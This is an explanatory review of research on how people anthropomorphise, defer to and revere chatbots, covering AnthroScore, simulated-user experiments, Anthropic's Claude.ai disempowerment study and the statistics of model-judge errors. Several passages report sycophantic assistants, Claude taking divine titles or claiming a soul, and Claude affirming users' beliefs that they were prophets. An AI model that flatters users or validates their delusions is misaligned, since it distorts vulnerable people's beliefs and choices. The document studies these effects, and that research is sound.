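A metaphor counted as human-like if its AnthroScore was above zero. "AI is a thief" scores above zero because "He is a thief" is a far more natural sentence than "It is a thief". "Teacher", "assistant" and "friend" also score as human-like, because English mostly uses these nouns for people. AnthroScore therefore detects when a writer casts AI in a human role, even if the writer doesn't attribute thoughts or feelings to it. An illustrator who calls AI a thief may mean only that a company copied her drawings. AnthroScore can also miss metaphors that do attribute a mental state. One respondent wrote,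 "AI is a computer actively thinking", but this answer would probably count as non-human because "It is a computer" is more natural than "He is a computer".

Over the survey period, the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34% and their warmth by 41%, while their competence fell by 8%. To measure warmth and competence, the researchers used a language model to compare the meaning of each metaphor with lists of words, such as words for friendly or cold people. All three figures are best read as relative changes. If 30% of metaphors had been human-like at the start, a 34% rise would take the share to about 40%. The warmth figure is harder to interpret because warmth is scored from −1 to 1, where a small change, such as from 0.05 to 0.07, is a 40% rise.

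Comparisons to a teacher, friend, assistant or god became more common, while comparisons to a computer, search engine or "synthesizer" (something that combines existing material into something new) became less common. The rise in "god" was statistically significant, but only 141 people gave such an answer, or about twelve a month. One said that AI "knows everything", while another described a deity with vast knowledge that lacks the empathy and morality to decide fairly. Both placed AI above humans in knowledge, but the second was also critical of it. Because the question asked for a metaphor, people who answered "a god" were not necessarily claiming that AI is divine.

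Changes in who answered could explain some of the overall trend, but probably not much. Women and non-white respondents gave human-like metaphors more often, and the share of white respondents fell from 74% in May 2023 to 61% in April 2024. But even if non-white respondents had been 20 points more likely to give one, that shift would have added only about 2.5 points to the total.

A rise in human-like metaphors doesn't mean that more people believed AI had a mind. Over nearly the same period, a growing share of Americans gave ChatGPT the lowest possible consciousness rating in surveys by Colombatto and colleagues. Both results can hold if the metaphors mainly describe what AI does. By 2024, more people had used a chatbot to draft an email or explain a topic, and "assistant" and "teacher" describe these uses better than "computer" does.

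Cheng and colleagues also examined whether people's metaphors predicted their trust in AI. They measured trust by asking respondents whether AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people. Demographics, the month of the survey and how much people used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the twenty metaphor groups raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Warmth and competence were stronger predictors than human-likeness. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others with similar answers, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

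The metaphors contain some information about trust, but almost four-fifths of the variation in trust remains unexplained, so one person's metaphor is a poor guide to whether that person trusts AI. The survey also can't separate cause from effect. Trusting AI may lead people to describe it warmly, but writing a warm or hostile metaphor may also have influenced their answers about trust, because the metaphor question came first.

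All of this evidence ends in August 2024, and more recent sources have asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey that asked which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. The blog Making Science Public (2025) argues, based on a reading of the academic literature, that metaphors for AI have shifted since August 2024, when those it catalogued included "oracle" and "crystal ball". Neither source can show whether the public's metaphors have continued to become more human-like.

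### Tone is not belief

AnthroScore suits writing about AI better than messages sent to a chatbot, because users address the chatbot as "you", and "he" or "it" cannot simply replace "you" in a question such as "What do you think?"

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduced HumT, a measure that doesn't need a named subject. It compares how probable a whole text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said". "Hello!" scores above zero and a block of computer code scores below, so HumT measures tone. It can measure how humanlike a chatbot's replies are, but on a user's messages it would mostly show that the user writes like a person.

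Their results also show why researchers shouldn't infer users' beliefs, or even their preferences, from a chatbot's tone. In five large datasets where people had chosen between replies, the preferred replies were slightly less human-like on average, by about 4% at most. The replies differed in many other ways, so tone may not have caused the choice. When participants compared a model trained to sound less human with the original, they preferred the new version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. After reading a human-like reply, one participant objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things".

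The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study mostly preferred the chatbot that said it cared. This may not conflict with the finding from the datasets, since the study's transcripts were about a student ignored by classmates, while the datasets consist largely of general requests. Even in one of the datasets, people preferred the more human-like reply when the user's message was a greeting.

### Recording who credits whom with a mind

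The codebook by Yan and colleagues was designed for conversations. It defines mind attribution as representing oneself or the other party as having a mental state or capacity, and it sorts each case by direction:

- user to self, as in "I'm feeling optimistic!";
- assistant to self, as in "I think that's smart";
- user to assistant, as in "What do you think?";
- assistant to user, as in "It sounds like you have a great plan already".

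The tenant's exchange from the start contains several of these attributions. When the chatbot says it is worried, it attributes a mental state to itself. When it adds that the tenant sounds tired, it probably attributes one to her. When she says "Thank you for caring about me," she attributes caring to the chatbot. "Thank you" alone would not do this, since it expresses only her own gratitude.

Most of the difficult decisions concern attribution from user to assistant, which is the direction that matters for studying what users think of chatbots. The codebook settles them with paired examples and rules such as these:

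| Counts as attributing a mind to the assistant | Does not count by itself |
|---|---|
| "Do you understand what I mean?" | "Do you know a good tutorial for loops?" |
| Asking whether it has any hobbies | "How are you?" |
| Praising "someone who really gets it" | "Great advice" |
| "I haven't told anyone this" | Describing a personal problem without that framing |
| "That's not too much, is it?" | "You're right" |

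These rules deal with much of the politeness that Nass and Moon attributed to habit, but denials remain a problem. Coders must score the language even when the statement is negated, so "I feel no sadness" counts as attributing a mental state to the speaker. Read literally, the same rule might count a user's "I know you can't feel anything" as attributing a mind to the chatbot. A researcher who wants to study belief should label denials separately.

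To apply the codebook at scale, Yan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Terra as a model judge. For each label, the judge received one message, the message before it and the rules for a single direction. The researchers instructed it to quote the words that justified a positive label and to return nothing if uncertain. They then trained a smaller language model, ModernBERT, on 1,560 of the conversations to reproduce the judge's labels. ModernBERT can classify the 216,751 messages in the main analysis in about 25 minutes on one graphics processor, while using the judge for the same task would have cost about $840. Both models agreed well with two trained human coders, although the independent check covered only 30 messages in each direction.

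### Simulated users and simulated assistants

Yan and colleagues generated 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges. In each one, a language model played a user, based on a description of that user and a reason for opening the chat, and a different model played the assistant. The baseline user was "an ordinary person chatting with an AI assistant". Other users had one added characteristic, such as extraversion, little experience of AI, or attachment anxiety (a fear of abandonment and a strong need for closeness). The assistants had neutral, sycophantic or "prosocial" instructions. The prosocial instructions told them to promote the user's independence. In half of the assistant conditions, the assistant also received facts about the user, as if from earlier sessions.

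On average, about 34% of the user messages in a conversation attributed a mind to the assistant. Assistants attributed a mind to themselves in 32% of their messages and to the user in 75%. Simulated users referred to their own mental states in nearly every message, so the researchers left users' attributions to themselves out of the main analysis.

Nine of the thirteen characteristics raised the share of messages that attributed a mind to the assistant. Attachment anxiety had the largest effect, adding 13.4 percentage points. Extraversion added 12.1 points, a lack of meaningful connection with others added 10.2, and a strong need to understand and predict things added 7.6. The three-factor theory predicts the last two increases.

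Separating who attributes a mind to whom was most useful for studying the assistant's style. Sycophantic instructions raised the assistant's attribution of a mind to itself by 15.2 points and to the user by 11.1 points, but they changed how often the simulated user attributed a mind to the assistant by only 1.0 point. A single score for each conversation could have shown a large rise in mind attribution without showing that almost all of it came from the assistant.

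Giving the assistant facts about the user raised the user's mind attribution by 3.2 points. Part of the increase came from simulated users asking how the assistant knew a detail they hadn't mentioned. The codebook counts these questions because they treat the assistant as something that knows things. Without them, the effect fell to 1.8 points. A real user might ask the same thing out of concern for their privacy.

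Attribution to the assistant was most common in the second exchange and then declined for three of the four models that played users, often because the conversation turned to the task. An assistant was 10.9 points more likely to attribute a mind to itself after a user had attributed one to it. In the other direction, the difference was only 2.1 points. Part of this asymmetry arises because users ask questions such as "What do you think?", which invite replies that begin "I think".

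### Whether "What do you think?" should count

Requests for the assistant's view greatly affect the measured rate of mind attribution. They appeared in at least 39.5% of the messages the judge labelled as attributing a mind to the assistant, and were the only evidence in 24%. The true shares are higher because the search phrases missed about two in five such requests. Dropping messages with no other evidence lowers the average rate from 34% to 26%. A stricter test, which excludes every message containing a view-seeking phrase, lowers the rate pooled over all user messages from 38% to 21%.

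There is a reasonable case for counting questions like "What do you think?", in which the user asks for a judgment rather than a fact, such as a deadline. People normally ask this of someone they think has a view, and the codebook is meant to measure how users treat the assistant in language, whatever they privately believe. It would also be odd to count "Do you understand me?" but not "Do you think I'm wrong?"

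But "What do you think?" is also the ordinary English way to request an assessment. A user who pastes in a cover letter and types it may want a list of weaknesses and hold no view on whether the software has opinions. People who talk to a chatbot in ordinary language have few other ways to ask. If habit alone can make people polite to a computer, it can also lead them to ask this question.

Even taken literally, the question attributes only a capacity to judge, which is part of what Gray, Gray and Wegner called agency, whereas "Thank you for caring about me" attributes experience. Since people attribute far more intelligence than experience to ChatGPT, the two kinds of message probably reflect very different views of it. The judge's instructions include marking whether each attribution concerns emotion, but the headline rate of 34% combines both kinds.

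The best solution is to count and report view-seeking requests separately. They may be more useful for studying deference than for studying mind attribution, because users are asking the chatbot to make a judgment. Removing them reduces the effect of attachment anxiety from 13.4 points to 6.5 and that of extraversion from 12.1 to 6.0, and the effect of neuroticism is no longer significant. The description of the extraverted user included "You state your views directly", which may have led the model to ask for the assistant's views too.

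To test whether people who ask a chatbot "What do you think?" believe it has a mind, researchers could ask real users to rate their chatbot's mental capacities and compare the ratings with the messages they had sent. If people who often ask the question gave the same ratings as people who never do, it would be poor evidence of that belief.

### What simulated users can establish

The 34% is a fact about four language models playing users, and the models differed widely:

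| Model playing the user | User messages attributing a mind to the assistant | Effect of attachment anxiety (points) | Effect of extraversion (points) | Effect of facts from earlier sessions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSim-8B | 52.9% | +18.2 | +22.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33.2% | +24.0 | +19.2 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3% | +1.6 | +0.6 | +9.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 17.8% | +8.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 |

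Attachment anxiety added 24 points with one model playing the user and fewer than 2 with another. None of the thirteen characteristics had a significant effect with all four models. Models that wrote longer messages also had higher rates of attribution, partly because long messages have more room for it. The choice of model playing the assistant had far less effect on the overall rate, which stayed between 32% and 35%. A team using only GPT-6.1 Sol to play the user would have concluded that attachment anxiety has little effect and that the assistant's knowledge of the user has a large one.

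Some of the effects may come from the wording of the descriptions. Yan and colleagues described the opposite of the lonely user, someone who has several people to talk to and feels understood. Theory predicts that such a user will attribute less of a mind to a chatbot, or at least no more, but with OSim-8B the rate rose by 11 points. In a follow-up check, the increase almost disappeared when the researchers ignored messages that repeated words from the description. A similar check made little difference to most of the larger effects, and adding a neutral description (for example, that the user is right-handed and has brown hair) hardly changed the average rate. Simulated users therefore respond to the content of a description but also repeat its wording, so researchers have to check for this each time.

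The few comparisons with people give reason to doubt the simulation's results. Yan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martina Mara and colleagues, which found that people's knowledge of AI predicted how much they anthropomorphised a language model better than their personality did. In the simulation, low knowledge of AI added only 3.3 points, much less than extraversion or openness. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because one study measured ratings and the other measured messages. But in other research that ran the same kind of study with both simulated and real users, the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the real users. It is therefore risky to conclude from the simulation that a chatbot's sycophancy has little effect on how users see it, and Yan and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of safety.

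Simulation allows experiments that would be impractical or unethical with people. Researchers cannot randomly assign attachment anxiety to volunteers, and no ethics board should let them pair a person in distress with an assistant instructed not to suggest professional help. Simulation is also an inexpensive way to find faults in a measure, such as the failure of word counts, before anyone applies it to private conversations. The most promising leads for studies with people are attachment anxiety and a lack of meaningful connection, because each had a significant effect with three of the four models. Estimating how often real users attribute a mind to a chatbot requires messages that real users wrote.

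## Finding deference and reverence in conversation logs

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for several of these patterns in users' messages from 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and runs the site.

They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone "situationally disempowered", not to measure deference itself. They define this state as holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. They rated each conversation's potential to cause each of these, calling the ratings reality distortion potential, value judgment distortion potential and action distortion potential. They also rated four "amplifying factors" they expected to make these outcomes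 more likely: authority projection, attachment, reliance and vulnerability (for example, isolation or an acute crisis).

### From conversations to clusters

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened the conversations, which no researcher read. It discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as debugging and simple factual queries. It also discarded attempts at misuse, because Sharma and colleagues think a chatbot should not empower someone pursuing a harmful goal. Although its instructions were to keep anything doubtful, it kept only 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

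A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then acted as the model judge. For each remaining conversation, it rated the three potentials and four amplifying factors as none, mild, moderate or severe. (On a test set, 96% of its ratings were within one level of a human labeller's.) If it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened.

Next, Opus wrote a short description of the behaviour behind each rating. A program clustered descriptions with similar meanings, and a language model summarised each cluster. The summaries contain illustrative phrases, not verbatim quotations. If a summary includes "may I sleep now", some users probably wrote something similar, but a reader can't tell how many did or in what words. Sharma and colleagues found during development that the summaries did not always reflect the conversations accurately. The method protects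 users' privacy, but it also prevents anyone from reading the conversations behind a puzzling result.

### Four levels of severity

The rules for authority projection require explicit wording. The judge must count a user's statement only if it could be rephrased as "I position you above me". "I trust your judgment over mine" qualifies, but asking "What do you think?", thanking the chatbot, or carrying out everything it suggests does not. Telling it "you are an expert lawyer" doesn't count either, because people write such things to get better answers.

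| Level | Authority projection | Attachment | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Treats the chatbot as a tool or peer and disagrees freely | Appreciates the help but forms no bond | Uses it as one resource among many |
| Mild | Occasionally says "you're the expert on this" | Looks forward to chats, with independent self-worth | Checks habitually and feels uneasy acting alone |
| Moderate | Regularly says "you know better than me" | "you understand me better than anyone" | Has difficulty functioning without it and feels distress when it is unavailable |
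| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | "I don't know who I am without you" | "I can't get through my day without you" |

Attachment covers only relationships between companions or equals. A user who tells the chatbot that it is wise and should decide for them is rated for authority projection but not attachment. The severe level of attachment includes sincere declarations of love and cases where users maintain a named persona across sessions with files describing its memories.

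In this study, reliance depends on what happens when the chatbot is unavailable. The judge is not supposed to infer it from long conversations, frequent visits or a wide range of topics. Reliance differs from over-reliance because a person could be severely reliant on a chatbot that had never misled them. Emotional dependence overlaps with both attachment and reliance.

### How common each pattern was

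The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the counts come from the paper. Each rate is a share of all the conversations sampled, including those the first model discarded.

| Pattern | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Conversations rated moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 | 539 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 | 4,150 |
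| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 | 3,850 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 | 31,222 |
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 |

The rates are shares of conversations, not users, so one person who greeted Claude as "Master" every morning that week could account for several of the 539 conversations. They also average over very different uses. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe distortion potential of any kind. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8% in the paper and about 9.5% in Anthropic's summary.

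Authority projection is the only pattern with more severe cases than moderate ones, probably because of how the levels are defined. A user moves from mild to moderate by saying the same sort of thing more often, but the severe level requires different vocabulary, with titles such as "master" and self-descriptions such as "servant". Someone who habitually uses those words can be rated severe without ever having been rated moderate. The vocabulary of the two levels does overlap, though, since "guru" appears in the summaries of both a moderate and a severe cluster.

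Action distortion potential was about 24 times as common as authority projection at the moderate and severe levels. In conversations with action distortion potential, users typically asked "what should I say" or "give me the script", accepted the chatbot's text and came back for the next instruction. In those with value judgment distortion potential, they asked "am I wrong" and seldom disputed the verdict. Many of these users were replacing their own judgment with the chatbot's, and they could do so without saying that its judgment was better, so a researcher who counted only explicit statements of superiority would miss most of them.

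The two potentials are still rough measures of deference. In one of the moderate action clusters, people asked for complete news articles to publish on online platforms. They delegated the writing but gave detailed specifications, so it is less clear that they deferred to the chatbot on any question. The ratings also depend on what the chatbot says. If a user asks whether it was wrong to skip a sister's wedding and the chatbot asks what matters to them, the conversation may get a lower rating than if the chatbot had given a verdict, even though the user wanted to defer just as much.

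### Mentors, masters and gods

Sharma and colleagues also examined which role users gave Claude in the 539 conversations. The most common was expert, mentor or adviser. These users called Claude "Sensei", "Maestro" or "mentor" and wanted direction on careers, relationships and other life decisions. Users who treated Claude as an owner or master called themselves a "servant", "dog" or "possession" and asked permission for routine decisions. The spiritual or divine role was less common, and the least common was parent or partner, in which users called Claude names such as "Daddy", "Mommy" and "husband".

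Opus assigned the roles to descriptions of eight clusters, so each decision determined the role of 67 conversations on average. The paper's error bars are based on 539 conversations rather than eight decisions, so they overstate the precision of the shares.

In the second-largest group, the deference was inverted. Users played the master, requiring Claude to address them with deferential titles and scripting its obedience. Under the rules, the judge should have rated these conversations as "none", but it flagged them, presumably because they were full of the language of hierarchy. Yan and colleagues guarded against this kind of error in their work on mind attribution by asking their judge about one direction at a time.

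The owner or master group may also include some inverted cases. According to the summary of one severe cluster, 15 to 20 conversations contain phrases like "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in Claude's replies. If Claude wrote the phrase, the master was probably the user. The 539 therefore include an unknown but substantial number of false positives. The screening model will also have discarded some genuine cases.

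The main evidence of reverence in conversation logs comes from users who gave Claude a divine role. In a severe cluster, users addressed it with titles such as "goddess", "Lord", "Eternal One", "Archangel Michael", "Prabhupada" and "Nyarlathotep". These conversations ran from 3 to more than 200 exchanges. Users asked for blessings and guidance, wrote things like "I belong to you", and treated Claude's statements about their chakras and life purpose as needing no verification. Some let it settle questions about marriage or a career change, while others still reasoned for themselves some of the time.

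The names suggest that these users were doing different things. Nyarlathotep is a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, so "In Your eternal chaos, I place my trust" could well be collaborative fiction. Prabhupada founded the Hare Krishna movement, and a follower who asks Claude to answer in his voice may revere the teacher without revering the software. People who ask for a message from the Archangel Michael may regard the chatbot as a medium, as others regard tarot cards. Only users who believe Claude itself is divine revere the chatbot, and the summary doesn't show how many users believed this.

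Inferring awe from reverence is even harder, so this study can't show how common awe is. A user can repeat a devotional formula every night without finding anything vast or hard to comprehend. Conversely, someone who writes that an answer left them speechless has expressed awe but hasn't placed the chatbot's judgment above their own, so the judge should rate the message as "none".

It can't provide a firm figure for reverence either. Fewer than 1 in 2,800 conversations combined a divine role with a moderate or severe rating for authority projection, but similar language appears under other headings. In a cluster rated severe for value judgment distortion potential, users told Claude "you are my guru" and accepted its pronouncements about their past lives, while Claude often took titles such as "goddess" or claimed to have a soul. In a cluster rated moderate for reliance, people brought Claude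 their dreams, omens and theological questions, some because they had no spiritual director. Users who believed they were prophets or gods are in a separate cluster, under reality distortion potential, because Claude had told them they were right.

### Attachment and reliance in the logs

Among the 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist. Romantic partnerships were also common, more so than friendship and advice. Most of the attachment was to Claude itself, with a smaller share to characters users had created.

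Users in the romantic clusters put a lot of deliberate work into maintaining the relationship. They kept records of anniversaries and shared history, wrote documents to restore a partner's personality in a new session, and grieved when a session ended. One summary includes the phrase "I must save him". Some users cried when Claude switched to clinical language. A moderate cluster is less dramatic and perhaps more troubling, because it consists of people who said they had nobody else to talk to. About half of them called the pattern a problem but continued it.

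Nearly all of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved heavy use for support, and compulsive use was common. In one severe cluster, users consulted Claude before nearly every action, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". In another, people in a suicidal crisis refused to contact anyone else. In moderate cases, some users asked whether they could eat a particular food or should call an ambulance, and others kept repeating the same anxious question after promising to stop. Claude often told this last group that they were seeking reassurance, and many agreed but kept asking. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people, while most had some support, and Claude filled the gaps.

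Heavy use was the most common indicator in these descriptions, yet under the rules heavy use alone is not evidence of reliance. No log covers the time when the chatbot is unavailable, so the judge has to depend on what users write before or afterwards, such as panicked messages about an approaching message limit or an account of a bad day during an outage. The rating is too low for users who cope badly but never mention it, and may be too high for those who write "I'd be lost without you" as a figure of speech.

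### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" with the example of a doctor, who controls access to prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their own health. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower a patient, and actually does so if they act against what the patient considers their best interest. The researchers rated potential because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a user values, which they would need to know to judge whether an action went against those values.

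They don't count deference itself as harm. Children reasonably defer to parents, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. They think deference becomes disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgments or actions that conflict with a person's values. Lange's account of when to defer depends mostly on whether the source is reliable. The concern with values adds to that account, because an adviser could be right about every fact of a job offer and still steer someone into a career they don't want.

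Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm, which the paper calls "actualized" disempowerment. For beliefs, the judge flagged 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, in which a user had adopted a false belief or become more convinced of one, and had said so or acted on it. These users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret.

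The judge counted an action only if the chatbot had influenced it and the user regretted it. This occurred in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Typically, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote something like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The judge found no cases of regret over a value judgment.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because many people never realise they were misled or never return to say so. This is convincing for regretted actions, but the figure for beliefs could also be too high, because the judge had to decide from the transcript alone whether a belief was false. For example, it might have labelled a user's suspicion that a colleague was working against them as false when it was true.

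Among conversations with at least moderate distortion potential, the share with signs of either kind of actual harm rose with the level of authority projection. Authority projection and attachment had among the strongest associations with actual harm of the four amplifying factors. This would be expected if people who place a chatbot above themselves are more willing to act on what it tells them.

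But there are other explanations. The same judge rated both from the same text, so an emphatic style ("you're always right, you've opened my eyes") counts as evidence for both. The people who report back may also be unusual. A user who regrets sending something Claude drafted will probably return to say so if they call Claude their mentor, but has little reason to if they have no particular regard for it. Some of the association could therefore come from who reports harm, even if harm were equally common among users who don't revere Claude. Users' ratings don't resolve this, because users rated conversations with distortion potential more favorably than average.

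### What a transcript leaves out

The judge's rules exclude role-play from reality distortion and reliance but not from authority projection, and the summaries of severe clusters mention creative role-play, "pet-play" and requests for Claude to "command" or "punish" the user. A person who writes a scene of submission may be in full control of it, since they chose the premise, can correct the chatbot when it departs from the script, and can stop whenever they like.

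Discarding all role-play would also be a mistake. In one severe attachment cluster, users called the relationship real in more than half of the cases, and the rest may include both fiction and undecided users. In a cluster of stories about characters in crisis, two users briefly disclosed their own distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma. A better test might be whether the user faces the decision outside the story. Asking "Master" which of two dragons to fight has no effect outside the story, but asking "Master" which debt to pay first could cost the user money, whatever they call the chatbot.

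Titles also mean different things in different languages. "Sensei" is an ordinary way to address a teacher or doctor in Japanese. Chinese speakers may call a taxi driver or a plumber "shifu", and in Spanish "maestro" can mean a schoolteacher or a skilled tradesman. The phrase "may this subordinate ask", from one of the severe clusters, resembles the humble self-reference of Chinese historical dramas. A judge that interprets these forms by English norms would overstate the hierarchy, and the human labels used to check the judge came only from English conversations. Jokes are also hard to classify. "Yes, boss" can be sincere, affectionate or sarcastic, and the words alone are often not enough to tell which.

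An invented conversation shows how these difficulties combine. A mechanic who wants to open a bicycle repair shop asks Claude, "Sensei, should I sign the lease?" Claude says the rent looks high for the income he expects. He replies, "You see these things better than I do. My brother says sign, but I trust you more." Claude suggests asking the landlord for the right to leave after six months. "As you command, master," he writes, with a laughing emoji. "I'll ask him tomorrow." Then he adds, "Actually, I think the rent is fine for that street."

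One rater could reasonably call this mild authority projection, because only "You see these things better than I do" clearly places Claude above the user, and that remark concerns a single subject. This rater would treat "Sensei" as a nickname and "master" as a joke, and would give weight to the last message, in which the user disagrees.

Another rater could call it moderate. Three of the four messages contain hierarchical language, which counts as high density under the rules. A lease is also a major financial commitment, and raters should increase the severity when the stakes are high. An emoji doesn't prove that he is joking, and he does intend to follow the suggestion about the landlord. A very literal rater might even call it severe because of the word "master", although that level normally involves authority over several areas of life.

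The two raters should agree on the rest. Attachment is rated "none" because trusting Claude more than his brother about rent is not an emotional bond. Reliance is also "none" because he says nothing about how he manages without Claude. Actual harm is "unknown" because "I'll ask him tomorrow" is a plan, and the rules forbid inferring an action from a plan. Later events, such as his signing a ruinous lease, don't change the rating.

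The tenant with the claim form never said that the chatbot knew better, so she would be rated "none" for authority projection. The mechanic would be rated higher, even though he overruled Claude about the rent and she accepted the chatbot's answer.

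## How labelling errors distort the counts

A model judge could easily mistake the mechanic's "As you command, master" for sincere submission. The judge in the Claude study found moderate or severe authority projection in only 539 of 1.5 million conversations, so a few hundred such mistakes would account for much of the count.

### Measuring a judge's errors

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a judge flags. Specificity is the share of everything else that it leaves unflagged. Suppose people read 1,000 conversations and find authority projection in 20. A judge that flags 18 of the 20 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also flags 49 of the other 980, its specificity is 95% and its false positive rate is 5%.

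This judge agrees with the human readers on 94.9% of the conversations, yet a program that never flagged anything would agree on 98%. Raw agreement is a poor guide to rare patterns for this reason, and researchers often report a statistic that allows for chance. For two raters, the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each flagged as many conversations as before but picked them at random. In the example it is 91.6%, so kappa is about 0.4. The program that never flags anything scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Krippendorff's alpha, which follows the same idea, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance. It can handle several raters and missing labels.

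Human raters seldom reach a kappa of 1 on subjective questions. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had a Gemini model label the messages of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. On a sample of 560 labels, kappa between the model and the researchers was 0.566. Agreement among the researchers, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.613. The model agreed with the researchers nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but disagreement was common in both cases.

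Neither kappa nor alpha separates missed cases from false alarms. Anyone who wants to correct a count needs sensitivity and specificity too.

### Why rare patterns are hard to count

A detector that looks reliable in a test can be wrong about most of its flags on real traffic if true cases are much rarer there. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested 14 detectors of risky behaviour in conversations with AI companions, using one positive example for every four negatives. With that mix, about 82% of the flags from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct. If only one message in 200 were a real case, the figure would fall to about 8%, because the detector would have many more negatives to flag by mistake. The paper therefore warns against treating its precision figures (the share of flags that are correct) as estimates for the full set of messages.

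Companies that monitor harmful posts have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system Pinterest uses to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

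Statisticians have a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The observed rate is the sum of the real cases the judge catches and the non-cases it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

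Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula for model judges. Take an invented judge that flags 0.10% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is 99.95%, the true rate is 0.0005 / 0.8995, or about 0.056%. In a million conversations, it flags 1,000, and about half of those flags are wrong. Small changes in specificity alter the answer completely:

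| Specificity | Expected false flags per million conversations | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.111% |
| 99.95% | About 500 | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | About 1,000 | 0 |
| 99.8% | About 2,000 | −0.11% |

The last estimate is impossible because a rate can't be negative. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the formula gives a negative result whenever the observed rate is lower than the false positive rate. A researcher who gets a negative estimate has probably underestimated the judge's specificity on that traffic, or has a small sample in which the observed rate is low by chance.

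Sensitivity matters much less in this example. Lowering it from 90% to 70% would raise the estimate at 99.95% specificity only from 0.056% to 0.071%.

People must read many examples to show that a judge has a specificity of 99.95%. If they check *n* negatives and find that the judge labelled every one correctly, the false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper confidence limit under the "rule of three". To bring this limit down to 0.05%, they must check about 6,000 negatives if they find no errors, or about 9,500 if they find one. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used the same rule in a study of a mental-health chatbot, where clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations for failures to offer crisis resources. With 600 conversations, the limit can't be lower than 0.5%.

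Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault it was meant to find in AI agents that carry out transactions. In one case it flagged nothing. The paper argues that a rate of zero from such a judge can't put an upper limit on the true rate unless people also label some of the data.

### The check on the Claude study

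Sharma and colleagues tested their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 English conversations. One person rated each conversation on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. The judge matched the person exactly on 74% of them and came within one level on 96%. Exact agreement was highest for authority projection, attachment and reliance.

The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a judge that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The main results count conversations rated moderate or severe, so a one-level error between mild and moderate moves a conversation into or out of the count. About 8,600 conversations in the main sample were rated mild for authority projection. If a judge wrongly raised even 3% of that number to moderate, it would add about 260 conversations to the count, nearly half of the 539.

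With only one human rater, it is also unclear how many of the mismatches were errors by the judge. Two careful people can disagree, as the two imagined raters of the mechanic's conversation did, and they might have done so just as often here.

One objection to the study is that misreadings may be as common as severe cases. The judge found severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three severe distortion ratings, in 0.076% of conversations. A person could easily misread one in every thousand ordinary requests for advice as sinister, and a language model may be no more accurate.

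The first screening weakens this objection. The smaller model had already discarded 93% of the conversations, so the judge labelled only 110,233. For all 539 cases of authority projection to be errors, it would have had to mislabel about 1 in 200 of these. For all the cases of severe reality distortion potential to be errors, it would have had to mislabel about 1 in 100. Those error rates are high for a good judge, but the remaining conversations are also the easiest to mislabel, because the screening had removed most of the plainly irrelevant ones.

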